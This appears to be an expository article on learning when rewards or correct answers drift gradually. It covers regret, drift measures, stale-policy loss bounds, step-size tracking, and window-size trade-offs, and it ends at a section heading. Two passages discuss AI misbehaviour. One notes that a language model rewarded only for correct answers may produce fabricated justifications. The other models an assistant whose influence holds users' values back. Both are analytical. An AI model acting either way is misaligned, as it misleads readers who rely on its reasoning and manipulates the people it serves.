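# Learning under gradually shifting reward functions: loss bounds, drift detection and abstention

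## What is a gradually shifting reward function?

In machine learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a learner tries to maximize the total it receives. The function shifts gradually when the number for the same action in the same situation changes a little from one step to the next. This change is called reward drift. Classical theory assumes that rewards do not drift, which makes sharp mathematical results possible. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) points out that real applications often violate this assumption.

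For example, suppose a service recommends one film at a time to a user. The situation is what the service knows when it chooses, such as the time of day and what the user watched last. The action is the film it recommends. The reward is 1 if the user finishes the film and 0 otherwise, so the average reward of an action is the probability that the user finishes the film. If a user who loved comedies slowly comes to prefer documentaries, the reward function drifts.

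### Policies, losses and two kinds of regret

A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses its action in each situation. The usual aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). A policy fitted to last year's tastes and not updated since is a stale policy. Work on prediction tends to use losses instead of rewards. A loss is a number the learner tries to keep small, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is one minus the reward.

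A total on its own means little. Sixty finished films out of a hundred may be excellent for a fussy viewer and poor for an easy one. Theorists therefore measure regret, the shortfall against some benchmark, and under drift the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. Static regret compares the learner with the single fixed policy that would have earned the most over the whole period. Dynamic regret compares it with a benchmark that uses the best policy for the current reward function at every step. In the simplest case, where a policy is just a choice of action, write $r_t(a)$ for the average reward of action $a$ at step $t$, and $a_t$ for the action the learner took. Then over $T$ steps

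$$\text{static regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t), \qquad \text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

The two formulas differ only in where the maximum is taken, but they can give very different values. Suppose the service makes one recommendation a week for five weeks. The chance that the user finishes a comedy falls from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, while the chance for a documentary rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in the same steps. A service that always recommends comedies earns 2.5 on average. Always recommending documentaries also earns 2.5, so the static regret is zero. Recommending the better genre each week would have earned 3.7, so the dynamic regret is 1.2, almost a third of that total.

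A slightly better service might switch to documentaries only in the last week. It earns 3.3, for a static regret of −0.8, which looks good even though the service still recommended the wrong genre in week four. Its dynamic regret is 0.4.

Besbes and colleagues note that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to the number of steps. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) doubt that the single best policy in hindsight is a realistic benchmark for settings such as robotics or network routing. They also cite Liu and others (2023), who argue that dynamic regret pushes algorithms to explore too much. The dynamic benchmark uses the current rewards, which no learner knows, so a large dynamic regret may reflect a hard problem as much as a bad algorithm.

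### Changes in the rewards, the inputs and the dynamics

In *A Practical Prior-Free Black-Box Framework for Piecewise Stationary Bandits*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2025) write the reward at step $t$ as $f_t(C_t, A_t)$ plus noise, where $f_t$ is the reward function, $A_t$ is the action and $C_t$ is the situation, drawn from a distribution $P_t$. Reward drift is a change in $f_t$. A change in $P_t$ can also lower the completion rate. For example, if the service opens in a new country, its mix of users changes, and the rate may fall even if every individual's taste stays the same.

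Researchers who study data streams, where a model predicts labels for a continuing flow of inputs, make the same distinction between two kinds of concept drift. "Real" drift changes the right answer for a given input, while "virtual" drift changes only the inputs. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on sunny days. Images taken in rain or snow are unfamiliar to the detector, but the drift is virtual because what counts as a car stays the same.

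The dynamics can change as well. A Markov decision process (MDP) models decisions in which an action affects both the present reward and the next state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. For the film service, the state might include how long the user has been watching tonight. A redesign of the app that makes people leave after one film changes the transition probabilities, even if each film's reward in every state stays the same. The best policy may well change too, so a changed policy does not prove that the reward has drifted.

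Because of this, theorists often measure changes in rewards and changes in transitions separately. Jali and colleagues total each kind of change, then add the two totals. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, first multiplies the transition total by the length of an episode, on the grounds that a change in transitions affects the value of every later step.

In practice, the separation depends on what the learner records. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to severely ill patients. If the severity of cases changes and nobody records it, the link between treatment and recovery appears to change even though the treatment works as it always did. Similarly, when children use a shared account on the film service more during school holidays, comedies do better although no one's taste has changed. For a service that cannot tell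 who is watching, this is reward drift, because the average reward of the same action in the same recorded situation has changed.

### Gradual and abrupt change, and how to measure them

Gerogiannis and colleagues divide changing environments into drifting ones, where the rewards change slowly, and piecewise stationary ones, where they stay constant between sudden jumps at unknown times. The user who tires of comedies over a year is an example of drift, while getting a new partner who hates comedies could cause a sudden jump.

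The data-stream literature uses "gradual" differently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains that in gradual drift, samples come from a changing mixture of an old and a new distribution, while smooth movement is called incremental drift. The distinction affects which evidence applies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) covers abrupt drift and the mixture kind but not incremental drift, which *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes as very difficult to detect because so little changes between neighbouring data points.

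Sources also disagree about whether predictable change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term for unforeseeable change and excludes the yearly return of summer heat, whereas *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* includes seasonal recurrence. If the film service has the date among its inputs, a December appetite for Christmas films is part of one fixed reward function. Without the date, the rewards seem to rise and fall every year. Old data that misleads now may then become useful again when an earlier regime returns, a possibility that Run and Ding (2026) stress in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* for agents that adapt by consulting their own history.

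Three measures of the amount of change recur in the theory. The drift rate δ is the most that any reward may change in one step. The variation budget $V_T$ adds up the largest change at each step. The number of switches, $N_T$, counts the steps at which anything changed at all:

$$\delta = \max_{t,\,a} |r_{t+1}(a) - r_t(a)|, \qquad V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a |r_{t+1}(a) - r_t(a)|, \qquad N_T = \#\{t < T : r_{t+1} \neq r_t\}.$$

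δ and $V_T$ are usually upper bounds on the true change. In an MDP, the maximum is taken over all states and actions, as in *Tracking Drift* (2026). The table applies these measures to the five-week sequence above and to two variations of it.

| Sequence | Comedy, weeks 1–5 | Documentary, weeks 1–5 | δ | $V_T$ | Switches | Changes of best action | Dynamic regret of "always comedy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
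| Gradual | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Abrupt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Wobbling | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1 throughout | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All three sequences have the same variation budget. Besbes and colleagues intended the budget to cover both continuous movement and discrete shocks, and they illustrate it with one example that spreads the budget over the whole period and another that uses up the same budget in the first third. The abrupt sequence has a higher drift rate than the gradual one, but the gradual sequence has more switches. The number of switches is therefore a poor description of slow drift, where something changes at every step and $N_T$ is close to $T$ however small the changes are.

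None of the three measures distinguishes the gradual sequence from the wobbling one, in which comedies remain the better choice throughout and a stale policy loses no reward. For this reason, *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) counts changes in the best action, which can be much rarer than changes in the rewards.

The drift rate $\delta$ and the budget $V_T$ satisfy $V_T \le \delta\,(T-1)$. A limit on the drift rate is more restrictive than a limit on the budget, and *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes sequences with only a bounded total variation as the larger class. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) traces the study of bandits under a per-step limit to a 2014 paper by Slivkins. A fixed $\delta$ still permits a large total change if the learner runs for long enough. At 0.2 a week, the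 budget can reach about 200 over a thousand weeks. *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (2018) therefore uses a smaller per-step limit for longer horizons.

### What the learner can observe

How hard a drift is to follow depends heavily on the feedback the learner receives. With full information, it learns the reward of every action, including those it did not take. An investor, for example, can also look up the prices of shares she did not buy. Even with full information, rewards can be noisy. A viewer either finishes a film or does not, and after 25 films the standard error of a completion rate near one half is 0.1. If the true rate falls by 0.2 from one batch of 25 films to the next, the fall is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference. More films would reduce the noise, but the viewer's taste keeps changing in the meantime. Besbes and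 colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting, because keeping more data makes the learner's estimates less noisy but more biased.

The film service has bandit feedback rather than full information, which means that it sees only the reward of the action it took. (The name comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines.) An action the service isn't taking can therefore improve without any change in the data it collects. Suppose comedies stay at 0.5 for all five weeks while documentaries climb from 0.1 to 0.9. A service that shows only comedies records an unchanged completion rate, even though by the fifth week it is losing 0.4 a week compared with showing documentaries.

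In a stationary problem, a learner can try poor actions less and less often. Jali and colleagues explain that under drift it must keep returning to them, because an action that is worse now may become the best one later. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that low noise makes estimation easier but does not remove the need to monitor actions that may improve while unobserved. Gerogiannis and colleagues build this monitoring into their algorithm, which replays a chosen set of actions at regular intervals.

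Sometimes the learner receives only comparisons, such as a person's report of which of two films was better. A comparison covers two actions, whereas bandit feedback covers one, but it doesn't show how good either one was. If the user tires of everything, so that comedies fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and documentaries from 0.7 to 0.3, the comparisons may not change. This does no harm when the service only has to pick a genre, but it matters if the service must decide whether to recommend anything at all. Comparisons are also least informative when the two genres are about to swap ranks, because the person is then nearly indifferent, though choosing the wrong genre at that point loses little reward. The people making the comparisons may also change their standards.

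The last case is a learner that gets no reward after deployment and sees only its inputs. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that detecting real drift typically requires labelled data. The reason, as Barboza and colleagues explain, is that if no input depends on the answer, a change in the rule that produces the answer doesn't change the distribution of the inputs. For example, if users' tastes change but they still open a recommendation app at the same hours, the policy becomes outdated without any sign of it in the data. The exception is an input that is affected by the reward. Users who no longer enjoy the recommendations may open the app less often, and the service can count visits even if it never learns who finished a film.

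### Where the drift comes from

Much of the theory treats drift as something that happens whatever the learner does. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, state the assumption formally: an "oblivious adversary" picks the sequence of reward functions independently of the learner's actions, and may do so before the first round. But a user may also tire of comedies because the service keeps showing them. Bandit theory has a separate model for this, which Besbes and colleagues trace to Gittins and Jones in 1974, where only the state of the chosen action can change. *Bandit algorithms for real-time data capture on large social medias* (2018) gives the standard names, "rested" for that model and "restless" for the one in which the other actions change as well. (Barboza and colleagues also speak of "exogenous" and "endogenous" drift, but they mean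 changes in a system's root inputs and changes in how its variables affect one another, whoever caused them.)

*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) argues that drift caused by an algorithm's own choices affects the learning process in the same way as real drift in the data. That seems right for the learner's estimates, which go out of date in either case, but it fails for regret. Suppose again that comedy rewards fall from 0.9 to 0.1 over five weeks, while documentaries stay at 0.5. A service that always showed comedies would record the same rewards whether tastes were changing by themselves or each comedy shown lowered the value of the next by 0.2. But a service that showed documentaries for three weeks and then comedies for two would earn 1.9 in total in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Dynamic regret subtracts the learner's rewards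 from the best available rewards on the same sequence of reward functions, but when actions change the rewards, different choices can produce different sequences.

One remedy is to include the cause of the apparent drift in the state. If the service records how many comedies it has shown lately, the reward for "a comedy, after three others" can stay fixed for years, and the apparent drift becomes ordinary transitions between states of an MDP. This works only if the service records the right quantity. It also leaves open which tastes the reward should count when recommendations change what the user wants, rather than how tired the user is.

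## How much does a policy lose as its objective moves?

How much a once-optimal policy loses depends on how far the rewards have moved since it was optimal and, in an MDP, on how much later rewards count. The usual weighting uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A policy's value is its expected total discounted reward, so a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

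### The cost of a stale policy

Suppose that the transition probabilities stay fixed and that no reward has changed by more than ε. A given policy still visits the same states with the same probabilities, so its value has changed by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Write π for the stale policy and π* for the policy that is optimal now. Then

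$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi) \;\ge\; V_{\text{old}}(\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; V_{\text{old}}(\pi^*) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; V_{\text{new}}(\pi^*) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The middle step holds because π was optimal for the old rewards. The stale policy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the optimal values move by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

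The factor of 2 in the bound cannot be reduced. If two actions have equal rewards, and the reward for the one the policy picks then falls by ε while the other rises by ε, the policy loses 2ε at every step. But the bound can be far larger than the actual loss. If every reward falls by 0.3, then ε is 0.3, but the old policy is still optimal because the differences between actions have not changed.

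Changes in the transition probabilities can cause larger losses than changes in the rewards. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) bounds how fast the optimal values change. The bound multiplies the rewards' rate of change by $1/(1-\gamma)$, but its multiplier for the transitions' rate of change grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

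With a drift rate of δ, ε is at most kδ after k steps. In a one-step problem, where an action affects only the immediate reward, γ is effectively zero and the stale policy loses at most 2kδ in round k. Over K rounds, this adds up to $\delta K(K+1)$, so the cumulative loss can grow quadratically with K. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this quadratic growth must eventually stop, because the policy can lose at most 1 per round. With δ = 0.001, the per-round bound reaches 1 at round 500.

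For example, suppose two actions have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and each round the first falls by 0.001 and the second rises by 0.001. The mean rewards are equal at round 100, and until then a policy that keeps choosing the first action loses nothing. After that, its loss per round grows by 0.002 each round. By round 300 the mean rewards are 0.3 and 0.7, so the policy loses 0.4 a round. Its total loss by then is $0.002 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200)$, or about 40. The general bound is about 90, because it doesn't account for the first action's initial lead of 0.2.

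Switching at round 200 would have halved the learner's delay and cut its loss to a quarter, about 10. The old action's reward doesn't show when to switch, because it falls from 0.6 to 0.3 at a constant rate before and after the crossing.

### Why the best action jumps

In this example, the best available reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5 by round 100 and then climbs again, changing by at most 0.001 a round. But the best action switches all at once.

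Xu shows that this can happen wherever two actions tie, because an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make one of them strictly better. To prove it, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a tiny amount and solves for the reward function that would produce the new values. That function differs from the original by less than twice the amount added. Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If a policy divides its choices equally among m tied actions and one becomes the best, (m−1)/m of the probability has to move, which is at least half.

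A small change in reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged unless the best actions in some state are nearly tied. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from a tie by the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in the state where that difference is smallest. If no value moves by more than some amount, the gap shrinks by at most twice that amount. Together with Xu's bound on the values, this means the old policy remains exactly optimal as long as the original gap exceeds $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With δ = 0.001 and a gap of 0.2, the policy stays optimal for about 100 rounds in the one-step problem, but for only about 10 steps when γ = 0.9.

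Zhang and colleagues also bound the total movement of the optimal values by the sum of the drift's length, its curvature (how much the speed of the drift varies), and a penalty for time spent near ties. When only the rewards change, this bound is never tighter than Xu's, which has neither of the last two terms. Those terms seem more useful as warnings that the best action may be about to change. In a small simulated MDP where Zhang and colleagues could compute the exact optimum, the penalty built up around the times when the best action actually changed.

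When the policy jumps at a tie, it loses little at first because the two actions are worth nearly the same. In the two-action example, a learner that switches 20 rounds late loses only 0.42 in total. Xu is more concerned about rewards that leave something out. If designers reward a language model only for correct final answers, sound reasoning and a fabricated justification earn the same reward when both reach the right answer. A tiny change in the reward could switch the model from one to the other, and a reader who relies on the reasoning could lose a lot. The bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ does not include the reader's loss, because it covers only what the reward function measures.

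Xu also proves that entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for choosing more randomly, makes the policy change smoothly with the rewards. However, the learner then sometimes picks the worse action by design. In the two-action example, a bonus with weight 0.1 leads the learner to choose the better action 88% of the time at the start, which lowers its expected reward by about 0.024 a round. Smoothness also doesn't help if nobody updates the policy. At round 300, the same policy would pick the wrong action 88% of the time.

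### A learner that keeps updating

Updating stops the loss from growing round after round, but noise prevents the learner from following the rewards exactly. Suppose the learner estimates the mean reward $\theta_t$ of one action. In each round it observes $y_t = \theta_t + n_t$, where the noise $n_t$ is independent from round to round and has variance σ². It then moves its estimate $x_t$ towards the observation by a fraction λ, called the step size:

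$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \lambda\,(y_t - x_t).$$

If the true mean rises by δ every round, the error $e_t = \theta_t - x_t$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,e_t + \delta - \lambda n_t.$$

The average error settles at the point where each correction, λ times the error, just makes up for the new movement δ. This gives a lag of δ/λ, which means that the estimate is about 1/λ rounds out of date. The variance $v$ of the error settles where $v = (1-\lambda)^2 v + \lambda^2\sigma^2$, so it equals $\lambda\sigma^2/(2-\lambda)$, or about λσ²/2 for small steps. Adding the squared lag to the variance gives

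$$\text{mean squared error} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\lambda^2} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A larger step shortens the lag but lets in more noise. The error is smallest at $\lambda = (4\delta^2/\sigma^2)^{1/3}$, where its square root is about $1.09\,\delta^{1/3}\sigma^{2/3}$. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the best step size is about 0.016 and the root error is about 0.11. A step size of 0.005 would raise the root error to 0.21, and a step size of 0.05 would raise it to 0.16. Because of the cube root, the drift must become eight times slower to halve the error. (A learner that averages over a window of recent data faces the same trade-off, with the window's length in the role of 1/λ.)

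For the two actions that cross at round 100, suppose each reward is either 0 or 1. Then σ is about 0.5, the best step size is about 0.025, and the estimates lag by about 40 rounds. A learner that observes both rewards in every round would switch at about round 140. Ignoring noise, it would lose about 1.6 in total because of the delay, while the stale policy loses 40 by round 300. More generally, a learner that picks the better of two actions from estimates loses at most the sum of the two absolute errors, so its expected loss per round is at most twice the root-mean-square error.

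The calculation assumes that the reward keeps moving in one direction. If it instead moved up or down by δ at random, the average lag would be zero and the movement would only add a variance of about δ²/(2λ). The best step size would then be δ/σ, and the root error would be $\sqrt{\delta\sigma}$. With the same δ and σ as before, the error would be about 0.03 instead of 0.11. Two drifts with the same rate can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to follow.

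Researchers have studied this kind of tracking since the 1960s. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) extend the trade-off to learners that follow the moving minimum of a loss by taking noisy downhill steps. Their bound again has a noise term that grows with the step size and a drift term inversely proportional to its square, so no step size removes both. They find that when drift is slow relative to noise, the learner reaches its lowest error sooner by starting with a large step and shrinking it towards the best constant value.

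*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) shows that no algorithm can improve on the cube-root rate of a well-tuned constant step in the worst case. The worst case is taken over all sequences with a given sum of squared changes, and the noise is Gaussian. Over a wide range of drift speeds, every estimator's worst-case error grows at least as fast as that of the constant step, even if the estimator can use future observations. For σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the result applies after about 250 rounds. The upper bound on the squared error is about 8,000 times the lower bound, so a better method could still reduce the error by a large constant factor.

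Khodadadian's analysis also covers persistent noise, such as a viewer's bad mood that lasts several evenings. If the correlation between one round's noise and the next is 0.5, halving with each further round, the bound on the root error rises by a factor of about 1.4. He proves that this kind of increase is unavoidable. The analysis also covers learners that estimate discounted values, which adapt more slowly because part of each new estimate comes from the old one. In the simplest case, with a single state, each update closes only a fraction λ(1−γ) of the gap between the estimate and the true value. At γ = 0.9, the estimate lags by 10/λ rounds instead of 1/λ.

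The best step size depends on the drift rate and the noise, which the learner usually doesn't know. Khodadadian therefore runs several trackers with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well. Comparing them requires an extra unbiased observation of the target in each round.

According to these formulas, faster drift calls for larger steps. HT-RL, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, instead lowers the learning rate when it estimates that drift has increased. Under noisy drift, it still outperformed fixed settings in all twelve comparisons, which covered three learning methods on four simulated control tasks. On one task, where the agent steers a point mass, it improved the final return of a standard deep Q-network from −324 to −128. HT-RL may have performed well because it estimates drift from the largest difference between recent and earlier reward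 averages. Noise increases that difference even when there is no drift, so HT-RL takes smaller steps when rewards are noisy, which is a sensible response to noise. HT-RL also adjusts two other settings, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

### When the target is a person's values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies an AI assistant that follows its user's values while the user adapts to a changing society. Its model has three moving points: E, the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions; V, the values the user actually holds; and M, the assistant's model of V.

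At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The user learns from experience, which moves V a fraction w towards E, but the assistant's influence also pulls V a fraction α towards M. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they note that it can be read as a type of AI influence. If E moves at a constant velocity v and there is no noise, the distances settle at

$$E - V = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v, \qquad V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}.$$

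Their default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step. The assistant then trails the user by 0.02, and the user trails society by 0.08. Without the assistant's influence, the user would trail by only 0.04. The gap between user and assistant doesn't depend on α, so someone who checks the assistant only against its user would find the same small gap however much the assistant holds the user back. The user also has little reason to leave. In the model, people use an assistant less as this gap grows, but at 0.02 they still use it more than 99% of the time.

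Tomašev and colleagues prove that under constant drift, the combined error of user and assistant always increases with α. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, since the assistant can only pull the user's values towards older ones. The assistant also observes V without noise, so a faster update is always better. If it had to infer the user's values from a few ambiguous conversations, the trade-off between lag and noise would return.

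The formulas also assume steady movement in one direction, whereas the model defines smooth drift as a random walk. Tomašev and colleagues treat the steady case as a lower bound on the error under random drift. That is right only if the random movement has the same average velocity. For a pure random walk with steps of 0.002, their equations give the user a root-mean-square lag of less than 0.01, compared with 0.08 for steady drift. (This leaves out social influence and the random exploration of values that their simulations include.)

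The simulations follow 1,000 user-assistant pairs in a space of 60 value dimensions, for 10,000 steps by default. Under drift, stronger influence left users further from E and lowered their utility, which is defined by closeness to E. Stronger influence also slowed users' recovery after a sudden shift in social conditions, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. A faster-learning assistant offset much of this delay.

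In one shorter run, society shifted abruptly at step 30 of 150. Users recovered quickly at α = 0.1 but stayed far from E at α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues describe the latter as a persistent state, but they prove that in their model the effect of any single shock eventually dies away. With the default λ and w, the slowest part of the error takes about 46 steps to fall by 63% at α = 0.1, and about 128 steps at α = 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, which is too soon to distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery at α = 0.5.

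They propose reducing α and raising λ whenever the user falls far behind society. In their simulations, this frees the user from the old values. But it requires measuring the distance between V and E, and they accept that a real system would have to use a proxy.

In one extension, people's values also shape society, so E moves partly towards the average user. Assistants that hold users back then slow E's drift too. Suppose, for illustration, that E responds to users as strongly as users respond to E. With the other settings at their defaults, E would move at a third of its original speed, and the user's lag would shrink from 0.08 to about 0.03. The usual measure of tracking error would improve, but only because E had slowed down.

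Because this model is linear, doubling the drift always doubles the lag, so there is no threshold beyond which people stop adapting. It also leaves out the polarization and backfire effects that Tomašev and colleagues mention, in which pressure to change a belief strengthens it. In an appendix they sketch a non-linear version where people ignore anyone whose values differ too much from their own, which can split the population into lasting clusters that follow different norms. The basic equations also keep α constant when people stop using their assistants, so an outdated model keeps influencing people who no longer consult it.

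The model also assumes that users should follow every movement of E. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong, for example when a society erodes its protection of human rights. In that case, an assistant that holds on to its user's older values might do some good.

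## How accurate can a learner stay when the correct answers drift?

The tracker in the previous section followed a single number. Most learners have to fit a rule that maps situations to answers. This takes more data, so when the correct answers drift, these learners have to rely on older data.

Suppose that at each step a learner receives an input, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. The learner has full information, because it can work out how every other rule would have done. The film service is in this position if it only predicts whether a user will finish a film she has already picked. The rules the learner can choose from are its hypotheses. Theorists usually measure the complexity of the set of hypotheses by its VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination.

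For example, suppose each hypothesis predicts "yes" (the user will finish the film) if she starts it before some cut-off hour, and "no" otherwise. A single starting time can get either label, but no cut-off gives "no" to an early start and "yes" to a later one, so $d = 1$. Adding the reverse rules, which predict "yes" only after the cut-off, raises $d$ to 2.

Below, a learner's error means how much more often it is wrong than the best hypothesis for the current step. Its dynamic regret is the sum of this error over all steps.

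### The window trade-off

The simplest response to drift is to keep a window of the last $m$ examples and choose the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on them. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the choice of $m$ as a trade-off between a sampling error and a drift error.

The sampling error arises because a hypothesis can look good by luck. With $m$ examples, the measured loss of every hypothesis is within about $\sqrt{d/m}$ of its expected loss over the window. The drift error arises because the window covers the past. Let δ be the most that the probability of any event can change in one step. The expected loss of a hypothesis then changes by at most δ per step, so its average over the window is within $m\delta$ of its current value. Ignoring constant factors,

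$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + m\delta.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $m = (d/4\delta^2)^{1/3}$, where the error is about $1.9\,(d\delta)^{1/3}$. With $d = 1$ and a drift rate of one in a million, the best window holds about 6,300 examples. The sampling error is then 0.013 and the drift error 0.006, for a total near 0.02. The same cube root limited the constant-step tracker.

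The learner can do better if some hypothesis is always right, because a single mistake then rules a hypothesis out. One that is wrong on 1% of inputs has only a 5% chance of surviving 300 examples. By contrast, measuring an error rate near one half to within 0.01 takes about 2,500 examples. The sampling error therefore falls to about $d/m$, and

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{d}{m} + m\delta,$$

which is smallest at $m = \sqrt{d/\delta}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{d\delta}$. Drift means that some old labels contradict the current rule even without noise. But the label from $k$ steps ago does so with probability at most $k\delta$, which adds up to only about $d/2$ contradictions in the best window.

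The table gives the best window and its error for $d = 1$.

| Drift rate δ | Window, no hypothesis always right | Error | Window, one hypothesis always right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 6,300 | 0.019 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.19 | 32 | 0.063 |

A thousandfold increase in drift multiplies the error by 10 in the first case and by about 32 in the second. The learner with clean labels still has the lower error at both drift rates.

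### Early bounds and their limits

Helmbold and Long began this theory in 1991 with a target rule that drifts while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. As Hanneke, Kanade and Yang recount in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015), the learner picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on a window of at least about $(d/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ past examples. This hypothesis errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if the past targets in the window disagree with the current one on at most $\varepsilon/24$ of inputs on average. For a constant drift rate $\delta$, this gives an error of about $\sqrt{d\delta\log(1/\delta)}$. Long removed the logarithm in the late 1990s with a more intricate prediction method.

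Helmbold and Long also proved that no algorithm can do much better. Their hard case divides a line into $n$ cells, each with its own movable boundary. Each example falls in one cell, so the learner gets information about any one boundary only once in $n$ steps on average. Some sequence of targets forces an error of at least about $0.14\sqrt{n\delta}$. The same case arises for rectangles and for flat boundaries in $n$ dimensions, so the square-root rate is the best possible for both, up to a constant factor.

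Bartlett's 1992 model allows the joint distribution of inputs and labels to drift, and it also allows noisy labels. Mazzetto and Upfal credit Long with the algorithm that attains the rate $(d\delta)^{1/3}$ in this setting, and Barve and Long with showing that this rate is tight up to constants.

A rough argument shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose the probability that a user finishes a late-night film has been exactly one half, and now starts to move up or down by $\delta$ a step. After $m$ steps it has moved by $m\delta$, but the frequency in $m$ observations has noise of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The noise is larger than the movement until $m$ reaches about $\delta^{-2/3}$, so until then the learner cannot reliably tell a rise from a fall. By then the probability has moved by about $\delta^{1/3}$, and a learner that must answer yes or no has a fair chance of choosing the less likely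 answer. If $\delta$ is one in a million, this takes about 10,000 steps, and the probability moves by about 0.01.

### Changes that the hypotheses can notice

Early bounds for joint drift used total variation to measure the drift. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, including events that make no difference to the learner. Suppose viewers switch from phones to televisions and nothing else changes. If no hypothesis uses the device as an input, every hypothesis keeps the same loss, but the total variation can be close to 1.

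Discrepancy, which Mohri and Muñoz Medina brought to the study of drift in 2012, counts only changes that alter the loss of some hypothesis. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a hypothesis class $H$, its symmetric form is

$$\text{Dis}(P, Q) = \max_{h \in H}\,\bigl|\,\text{loss of } h \text{ under } P - \text{loss of } h \text{ under } Q\,\bigr|.$$

The switch to televisions has a discrepancy of zero, but some harmless changes have a nonzero discrepancy. If all the hypotheses give the same answer on certain inputs and that answer becomes wrong, their losses rise together. This makes the discrepancy positive even though the best hypothesis stays the best.

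Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, point out that discrepancy also has the advantage that a learner can estimate it from finite samples, which is not generally possible for total variation. They study data that arrives in segments, such as months, with many examples from each past segment and fewer from the current one. Their method gives every example a weight instead of discarding old data. Their bound adds the discrepancy between an example's segment and the current one to that example's loss, which favours lower weights for segments that differ more.

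Putting all the weight on a few examples increases the sampling error. If the weights $q_i$ sum to one, the effective sample size is $1/\sum_i q_i^2$. Suppose a learner has 100 current examples and 900 old ones, and gives each group half the weight, spread evenly over its examples. The effective sample size is then 360, compared with 1,000 if all examples had equal weight and 100 if the learner used only the current ones.

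A window is a special case of weighting past examples, in which recent examples share the weight equally and older ones get none. The more general scheme can give examples from last December more weight than those from last month, which helps when an earlier regime returns. But the general scheme depends on having many examples from the same distribution. When every step has its own distribution and provides only one example, the learner cannot estimate the discrepancy between two steps.

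### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

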